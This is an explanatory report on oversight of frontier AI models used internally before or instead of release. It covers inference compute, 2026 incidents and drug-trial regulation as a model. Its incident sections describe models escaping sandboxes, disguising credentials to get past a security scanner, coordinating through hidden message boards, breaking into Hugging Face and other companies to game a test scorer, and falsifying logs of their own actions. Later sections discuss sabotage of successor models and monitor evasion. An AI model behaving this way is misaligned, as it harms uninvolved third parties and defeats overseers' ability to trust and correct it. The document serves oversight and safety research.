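# Oversight of costly AI models used inside companies before or instead of release

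## What AI companies run before or instead of release

Companies that build general-purpose AI models use them internally before customers can buy them. For weeks or months, engineers write code with a new model, researchers run experiments with it, and safety staff test it. Some models never go on sale. These companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). All three build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and they usually have a more capable model internally than any the public can use.

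Internal use means using an AI model for real work inside the company that built it. Many papers call this internal deployment, and their definitions differ slightly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Read literally, that excludes a model that is also on sale, unless the company's own configuration of it counts as a separate system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes such models if the company runs them internally with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition suits an overseer better, because what a model can do depends partly on how much computation its user uses to run it.

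### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, which the company pays for once. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run the finished model, and somebody pays for it with every task. An inference budget is the most inference compute, or money, that a user may spend on one task. People often measure this spending in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

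For years capability rose mainly with training compute, and lawmakers built on that: the EU's AI Act singles out models above 10^25 operations. In 2024 OpenAI published a chart for its reasoning model o1 in which accuracy on a mathematics test also climbed with the compute spent on each question. The essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a rough exchange rate between the two. Ten times more inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute (pre-training being the first and usually largest stage of building a model). As a rule of thumb:

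effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model built with 10^24 operations is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one built with 10^27 operations. This estimate is too rough to rely on for a particular model, because many techniques for using more inference compute stop helping at some point, and the gains are largest where answers can be checked, as with proofs and computer programs. But the estimated gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by several hundred, so ignoring it would be a serious omission even if the true gain is much smaller.

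A user can spend more inference compute in three ways, and the largest runs combine them.

- Longer reasoning: the model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. Some products offer this as a setting with low, medium and high levels.
- Many attempts with a choice among them: the model tackles the same problem again and again, and a majority vote, a second model or a checking program picks the winner. The cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts.
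- Teams of agents: an agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line. One agent can split a problem up, hand the parts to others and have them review each other's work.

### Four cases of internal use

An unreleased model used inside an AI company is usually awaiting release. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described results from an internal model that the company was still working to release responsibly.

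Other models are never released to the general public. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data and keeps for its own engineers. Anthropic had no plans to sell Claude Mythos Preview generally, and gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. A company may hold a model back for safety or for competitive advantage, since a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner while rivals lack it. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model will be released late or never, and the company may not know yet either.

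A company may also run a released model internally with a far larger inference budget than its customers use. This case is probably the easiest to overlook, because the model and its name are the same as the product's. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes OpenAI's account of a mild instance, in which the company ran GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale, for 17 hours solely to put a mathematical proof into a form that a computer could check. A customer with enough money could have done something similar, but few have a reason to.

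The remaining case is an internal variant with fewer safeguards. Developers keep helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, partly because refusals during a test would hide what the model can do. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview while training was under way. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Testing is a good reason to have these models, but having them also means that some employees can use a model that is stronger than the public one and will answer anything.

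### How long models stay inside

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues compare this with three weeks for GPT-5, launched in August 2025, and conclude that internal-only periods have become shorter. The evidence for this is thin, because the three weeks is how long METR, an independent evaluator, had access before launch, and OpenAI's own staff may well have had the model for longer. OpenAI also had a stronger model than GPT-5 that summer. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that this model, which had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, would not be released for months.

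The 2026 cases do not suggest that periods of internal use are steadily getting shorter either. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI set its mathematics model to work on 1 September, and Mills (2026) still listed it as unreleased in *AI employees sound alarm* on 24 November, so it went unreleased for at least twelve weeks. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, told her that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than any they had released.

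It is also hard to define when oversight should start. OpenAI said in September that training of its new model was "ongoing", but about 10,000 copies of the model had already done days of work. A rule that applies only after training ends would not have covered any of that work.

### A costly system on show: the o3 preview

In December 2024 OpenAI showed a preview version of its o3 reasoning model that it never sold in the same form. It invited ARC Prize, a nonprofit, to test the preview on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two runs on the same 100 unpublished puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute.

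The token counts fit that ratio. The small run used 33.5 million tokens and the large one used 5.7 billion, about 170 times as many. Both runs used around 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the additional 11.8 percentage points came from more attempts, not longer reasoning. ARC Prize put the cost per puzzle at $26 for the small run and $4,560 for the large one, compared with about $5 for a person. The costs of the two runs are estimated from the list prices of other OpenAI models, so they are only rough.

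When OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, it confirmed that this was a different model from the preview and didn't offer the preview's level of test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Compute doesn't explain the whole drop from the preview's 87.5%, because OpenAI had also included most of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles in the preview's training and had tuned the released model for chat. Still, anyone who judged by the April product would have badly underestimated what OpenAI could run in December.

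### The gap in late 2026

The best public view of what companies now hold back from release comes from mathematics, because people who have never used a model can check a proof it produced. They couldn't do the same with, say, a month of internal research on AI.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mathematicians had added 0.8 percentage points in the previous 37 years. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the employee who set the task had no mathematical background and mostly contributed encouragement. Claude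 tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. After it was told to try again, it coordinated about 60 subordinate agents for a day and a half. The effort took 31 million output tokens in total.

OpenAI's run in September was much larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Around 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens on this and several other problems, which Willison priced at $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would then be about $6.5 million, consistent with the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed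 by credit controversy* (2026). Anthropic's August run would have cost around $1,550 at the same rates.

A month later the same OpenAI model produced results on 372 open problems, this time on small budgets. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer plan, and almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published nothing for more than nine in ten of them. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the true cost per result is around ten times higher, though still low.

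In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with an unreleased research version of Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and comes with millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

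The cheap October results are evidence of a gap between the internal and public models themselves, because a university department could have afforded those runs but had no access to the model. A comparison of working times is weaker evidence. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on problems close to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, with Claude and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, before their breakthrough in August. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days, but the OpenAI team had heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had fallen, which is valuable information, and it spent on a scale that few mathematicians could. The company also could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

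### Why public tests lag behind

Outside testers may lack the model, the budget or both. For the October results, they lacked only the model. ARC Prize had access to the o3 preview, but its public leaderboard caps spending at $10,000, and the large run came to $456,000 at estimated prices. Spending more does not always help, since o3 left some puzzles unanswered even on its high setting. In the Navier–Stokes case, outsiders had neither the model nor the budget. A published score therefore measures a product run on a modest budget, often weeks or months after the company's staff began using something stronger.

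Delaney and Acharya welcome the testing that companies do during the delay before release, and suggest that defenders could use that time to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same tools. This only works if someone outside the company knows what is coming, but the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Stix and colleagues quote, found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

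Three kinds of overseer have to deal with AI models used inside companies before or instead of release. A company's risk officer can see the model and the real budgets, but works for the people who want to use the model. A regulator has legal powers, but often has little information beyond the documents that companies file. An outside assessor, who is independent of the developer, may have the skill to test a model but can examine only what the developer gives access to.

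Their tasks have a natural order. First, the regulator sets rules on which models and uses are covered, and the risk officer interprets them. The risk officer then has the model tested with the budget staff will actually give it, and decides who may use it and for what. Next, the company reports to the regulator and the public, and outside assessors examine the model and the company's evidence. The final task is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, hold it back or stop. When staff start using a model partway through its training, as OpenAI's did in September, the first few tasks must be done before there is a finished model to test.

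## What can go wrong while a model is used only inside the company

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains how a powerful model can harm people who have never used it, even if the company only owns it or uses it internally. Thieves may copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Employees may misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training. Many AI companies' safety policies centre on tests shortly before release. This approach suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, but not frontier models, because all of this could already have happened by the time of the tests.

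METR added that theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A company can end misuse by switching the model off, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens have to secure them from the start, and METR wanted something similar for AI: tests before wide internal use, monitoring of that use, and disclosure of dangerous capabilities.

The essay cites no actual incident, but there are now many. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through that many cases. Most are probably minor. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found only four cases as bad as the break-ins described below.

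### Five hazards and the evidence for each

An overseer has five hazards to look for. In the table, "observed" means a company or an outside investigator has documented a case. "Inferred" means the separate steps are real or well supported, but nobody has documented a case of the whole chain. "Conjectured" means the chain depends on a step with no public example.

| Hazard | Chain of steps | Grade |
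|---|---|---|
| A model misuses its access | Staff let the model work on code, training runs or weights. It meets an obstacle or follows an unintended goal. It uses access that nobody meant it to have, and the company notices late. | Observed for broken limits and break-ins; conjectured for deliberate sabotage |
| An employee misuses or steals a model | An employee can use a strong model that refuses little, or can reach its weights. The employee plans an attack with it or copies it. Controls miss this or catch it too late. | Inferred |
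| A test harms outsiders | The company switches safeguards off to measure what a model can do. Containment fails. The model attacks a real system whose owner never agreed to the test. | Observed |
| Automated AI research outruns the checks on it | Models do more of the work of building their successors. New models arrive faster than staff can examine them. A fault in one model passes into the next. | Inferred |
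| A few people hold a capability nobody else knows of | The company keeps its best model to itself. The model's advantage grows out of sight. Its owners use that advantage before anyone outside can object or prepare. | Conjectured |

### Models that overstepped their limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began to use an unreleased model built to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, and then published the results. OpenAI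 soon closed the submission, but competitors had already seen the method and built several record-breaking entries on it. On another task, when a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, the model disguised the credential and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get round the scanner.

OpenAI paused staff access, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was low in severity. So a company that watches closely can catch a model overstepping in daily work. But the replay is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI built them with these failures in mind.

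Delaney and colleagues list worse possibilities. A model might copy its own weights out of the company, corrupt the training of its successor, or do badly in tests to hide what it can do (sandbagging). None of the 2026 incidents is a confirmed case of a model doing any of these to serve a lasting goal of its own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A test is not strictly internal use, because the model is not doing real work. But companies run tests in the same weeks as internal use, sometimes on shared infrastructure and often with safeguards switched off. An overseer who ignored tests would have missed the most serious incidents of 2026.

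The largest incident hit Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on this model were supposed to work separately and offline. During training in May, they began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and some got onto the internet. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. On 4 July, the traffic crashed the store. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not know what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

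By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, took control of several groups of servers and obtained some private data. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.

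Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out the correct answers by cheating, but they wrote that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

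Agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and probably unauthorised. Many carried on anyway, so this was not an innocent mistake about what was allowed. A few refused. Some also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which matters for any oversight that depends on logs.

METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not investigate the breach of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also redact their text, though METR stated that it disclosed any other important redactions in the report.

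### The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic later found a fourth that its first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

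| Claude model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs; took credentials and user data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
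| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security firm's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Unnamed research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In July Anthropic blamed this mostly on faulty test set-ups and less on the models. It changed its mind in September, after replaying the Mythos 5 run from various points and editing the evidence in front of the model each time. When the evidence pointed more strongly to real systems, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had twisted the evidence to suit the task and had been reckless in pursuing it. It also admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude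 had written about its own beliefs. In the three cases it studied closely, it found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

The research model stopped attacking, but in most replays it continued, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Much less is publicly known about the Meta case. The company confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. It is not established what the Meta model's reasoning showed.

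In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during another exercise run by Irregular. The exercise again had an internet connection that it should not have had, and its fictional target shared a name with a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular said it had notified the relevant companies in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them.

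OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Fixing internet connections would not prevent every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

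Poor containment therefore explains how most of these models reached real systems, but not why they attacked those systems or kept going. The evidence about why they did so is good for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, thin for Google's and almost absent for Meta's. In the well-documented cases, the models were trying too hard to finish a task, which is a much weaker claim than saying they wanted to escape or seize power. They still harmed companies that had nothing to do with the tests, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks.

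### Misuse and theft by employees

None of the break-ins above involved a malicious employee. The reason to worry about one is that some employees can use helpful-only models, and an even smaller group can access the weights. Delaney and colleagues treat copying the weights as a separate kind of harm from misuse inside the company, because whoever has the copy can train away its safety measures and the developer can no longer switch it off.

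*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that employees with the right permissions can often rewrite an internal model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems. An employee could turn the model to a harmful purpose deliberately, or by accident with a badly written instruction.

In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said the security standard it was then applying did not cover sophisticated insiders. Ordinary limits on staff access can stop a careless or weakly motivated employee, but they offer much less protection against one working with a foreign intelligence service.

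### Research that moves faster than its checks

AI companies want to automate AI research because skilled researchers are scarce and a lead in AI helps a company build the next one. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI was already writing about 90% of the company's code in 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did before late 2025.

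Speed is a hazard only if the checks fall behind, and the evidence on whether they have is mixed. In its February report Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the risk was low, though it may have been. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", as Mills noted. But OpenAI did slow down after the Hugging Face intrusion. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

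Stix and colleagues describe the most worrying version of this hazard. A company uses a scheming model, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. The model gains computing power and influence over its successors while it appears to do its job, and by the time anyone notices, the company can no longer correct it. This goes well beyond what happened in 2026, when the Hugging Face agents coordinated and some tampered with records, but only for the sake of a test score.

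### A capability that only a few people know of

Stix and colleagues also worry about a company whose models work as intended. If automated research made such a company's private models far better than anyone else's, its leaders could gain economic and political power without any government noticing or limiting it. Democratic institutions might then weaken, gradually or suddenly.

The first step has already happened, since companies hold models that outsiders know only from announcements and leaks. Nobody has shown that a company has used a secret model to gain political power, so the rest is conjecture. METR's essay gives a more modest example of how secrecy can do harm well before anything like a seizure of power. If people don't know that a private model can produce photographs indistinguishable from real ones, they have less reason to be suspicious of images, and whoever controls the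 model can fool them.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues offer overseers a way to examine such risks. They separate models that misbehave on their own initiative from employees who misuse models, and consider three factors for each:

- Means: does the model or employee have the skill to cause the harm, and to do it without being seen?
- Motive: is the model or employee inclined to cause it?
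- Opportunity: do the permissions, monitoring and other controls leave a chance to do it undetected?

A model needs means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, so a company could in principle argue that a model is safe by ruling out one of them. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three, in case one argument fails. They expect arguments from lack of means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments from lack of opportunity hold up best when people regularly test the controls by attacking them. In the long run, motive will probably matter most, since very capable models in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity. The standard the company has to meet is that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of models already available to the public.

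If a company lets its newest model review changes to the code that trains the next one, the reviewer may leave a flaw in place, perhaps one that weakens a safety test or skews the training data. The next model is then trained with the flaw, and may later become the reviewer itself.

Arguing that the model lacks the means is almost useless here, because a reviewer that can find subtle flaws can also ignore one, and doing so looks the same as an honest oversight. The risk officer can still test whether the model could plan this without revealing it in its written reasoning. But that reasoning is less trustworthy than it once seemed. Delaney and colleagues point to at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to write what its trainers like to see. This affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

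To assess motive, the risk officer would look at logs of past misbehaviour, at cheating during training, and at "honeypot" tests, which give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave. Delaney and colleagues would also count serious incidents at other companies, since the theoretical reasons for such behaviour are not specific to one developer. After 2026 it would be hard to argue that frontier models don't cheat to complete tasks, but there is far less evidence that any of them has a motive to corrupt its successor. The motive to cheat could be enough, though, because if the company rewards the reviewer for getting changes approved quickly, the reviewer may learn to approve them without checking them properly.

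The company has the most control over the model's opportunity to cause harm. The risk officer should find out how much code goes into use without a human reading it, and whether the model can approve its own changes. Staff can plant flaws and count how many get past the reviewer and the monitors. They can also train a deliberately disloyal model and check whether the same controls detect it. A second model that reads the reviewer's reasoning is useful but can be misled. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

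An employee who can edit the instructions of the model that reviews code could also tell it to skip a file, which would take far less skill than hiding a flaw from it. On this evidence, a company should not let the model's approval be final for any code that affects training data or safety tests.

### Is a model safer if it stays inside?

There is a good case that using a model only inside the company is safer than releasing it. The company knows its few internal users and can vet them, log what they do and withdraw access at once. The public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach, which is why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general sale. Delaney and colleagues think that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one on sale, and possibly harder. Limited internal use can also be the safest way to discover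 problems. OpenAI found problems with its long-running model this way, after its usual tests had missed them, and could stop and fix them before any customer was involved.

Defenders of this view can cite the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that the incidents show careless testing, which is easier to fix than a dangerous model. OpenAI had run the model without the protections it gives customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. OpenAI already monitored written reasoning in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. If it had, the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

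Companies routinely give internal models more access and fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that a chatbot on sale cannot run code on its maker's servers, whereas an internal research system may read private code, change experiments, start training runs and call on other models. Companies accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance because they trust their staff, but vetting staff does not vet the AI agents that also act inside the company. The tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion launched tens of thousands of these agents.

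Logs don't help much either if nobody reads them in time. An OpenAI team saw the first signs seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. Evidence of Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed in the company's transcripts until August.

All five hazards in the table can occur without customers. An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills in November: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The strongest reason to keep a model inside the company is that it prevents misuse by customers, and an overseer should give the company full credit for that.

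Until a company releases a model, it also lacks evidence from public use about whether the model is safe. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

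## How regulators oversee drugs, medical tests and modified organisms that are not on sale

When volunteers first take a new drug, there is no evidence from public use about whether it is safe. Regulators get involved before the drug goes on sale. In the United States, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first dose and give it time to object. Similar problems arise with medical tests that hospitals and laboratories make for their own use and never sell, and with genetically modified microbes that biologists work with for years but nobody plans to market.

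Kwon and Casper trace many of the gaps in AI regulation to assumptions taken from the regulation of marketed products, namely that development ends before deployment begins, that risks come from external use, and that duties start at market entry. Regulators can do without these assumptions, as they do for drug trials and modified microbes, but the rules for in-house medical tests show that such assumptions can be hard to drop later.

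### Drugs: notice before the first dose

The US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), which the FDA has amended many times. They cover any experiment in which a person receives a drug, and they define an experiment as any use of a drug except that of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by calling the use routine or giving the drug only to its own staff. Drugs meant only for tests in test tubes or laboratory animals are largely exempt, so the main duties begin when people are at risk.

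The rules for drugs that are not on sale can also apply to a drug that is. Researchers may study a marketed drug without filing only if, among other conditions, they don't use a dose, route of administration or patient group that significantly increases the risk. The closest AI equivalent is a released model that the company runs internally on a far larger inference budget than its customers use, because the evidence of the model's safety comes from smaller budgets.

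A trial normally goes through these steps:

1. The sponsor, meaning the company or person responsible for the trial, files an investigational new drug application (IND). It contains a plan for the coming year, a protocol for each study, details of how the drug is made, the results of animal tests, and any earlier experience in humans.
2. The sponsor waits 30 days. If the FDA has not objected by then, the IND takes effect. The FDA can also clear it sooner.
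3. An institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in trials, approves each study and keeps reviewing it.
4. Phase 1 begins, usually with 20 to 80 people, to learn about side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works for a particular condition in up to several hundred people. Phase 3 usually takes several hundred to several thousand.

The sponsor must amend the protocol before raising the dose or lengthening the treatment beyond the plan, or significantly increasing the number of participants. The new version can begin once the sponsor has sent it to the FDA and the review board has approved it, without another 30-day wait. If participants are in immediate danger, the sponsor can change the protocol first and notify the FDA afterwards.

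Sponsors must also report harm quickly. They have 15 calendar days to report a serious reaction that was unexpected given the trial's documents and that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The 15-day deadline also applies to worrying results from animal tests or other companies' studies. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which makes it easier for a company to report early.

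The 15-day deadline starts when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies for reporting, and the seven-day deadline starts when the sponsor first receives it. For AI, the starting point could matter more than the number of days. In the Hugging Face case, a deadline that depended on OpenAI's own conclusion would have started in July, while one that ran from receipt could have started in May if the early signs had looked serious enough to count.

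The FDA's main power is the clinical hold, an order to delay a study or suspend a running one. An official can impose it by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The sponsor may then enrol nobody new, and people already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA decides that stopping would be bad for them. Only the FDA can lift the hold. It can put a phase 1 trial on hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk. It can also do so if the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risk, so it does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous before stopping a trial.

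FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the procedure is so quick because reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should start, and because a study can change a lot once it has begun. Letting studies start easily is acceptable because the FDA can stop them almost at once. The sponsor must also end the relevant studies within five working days if it concludes that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk.

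The rules also remove most of the commercial reasons to keep a drug in trials. The sponsor cannot sell or test-market the drug, needs the FDA's permission to charge participants, and can generally recover only direct costs. It also may not unduly prolong a study once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval. A drug in trials therefore costs its owner money, whereas an unreleased AI model can be valuable to its developer from the first day by writing code and running experiments. An AI company could therefore benefit from keeping a model in the equivalent of phase 1 indefinitely.

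FDA staff can inspect and copy trial records, but outsiders learn much less. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA does not disclose that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless its existence is already public. A separate US law requires sponsors to list most trials beyond phase 1 in a public registry.

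### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly activates the immune system's T cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo, in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues treated the six in intensive care and describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

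Staff began a new infusion every ten minutes, so the last of the eight men would have started about 70 minutes after the first. The first symptoms, including severe headaches and shivering, appeared about an hour after each man's infusion, so staff had almost no time to learn from one volunteer before treating the next. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first man was already ill when the last received the drug. All six men given the drug were critically ill within 16 hours, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All survived, but one developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

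The dose had looked very cautious. According to Sims's slides on how to choose a first dose, monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, which corresponds to about 16 mg/kg in a person. The usual tenfold safety margin would have given 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero, the drug's developer, used a 160-fold margin and chose 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

A different method estimates the smallest dose that could have any effect in a human. From test-tube data, Sims puts this at roughly 0.001 to 0.003 mg/kg, so the volunteers received about 30 to 100 times the dose at which the drug might start to act. The higher estimate comes from the mouse antibody on which TGN1412 was based, and nobody knew how the two compared in strength. But even a rough estimate would have been a strong warning.

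When certain T cells mature in macaques, they lose the molecule that TGN1412 binds to, whereas the human cells keep it. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* offers this as a possible explanation for why the monkeys did not react to the drug. The large safety margin did not help because the monkey test could not detect the danger.

British and German regulators had approved the trial. British investigators later found no fault in how the drug was made or given, although Attarwala lists other lapses, including poor medical records and a doctor without suitable qualifications. The trial documents had mentioned a possible release of cytokines, the immune signals that made the men ill. So prior review does not guarantee safety, especially when the reviewers rely on the same misleading test as the company.

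The British government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that one was to give the first dose of such a drug to a single person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop. European guidance followed in 2007, and regulators revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016.

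The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now expects sponsors of first trials in healthy volunteers to:

- start below the dose at which they expect the drug to act, unless they have a robust scientific case for more;
- treat one person first in each group, and review the results before treating the others;
- set the largest permitted increase between groups, and a maximum exposure, in advance;
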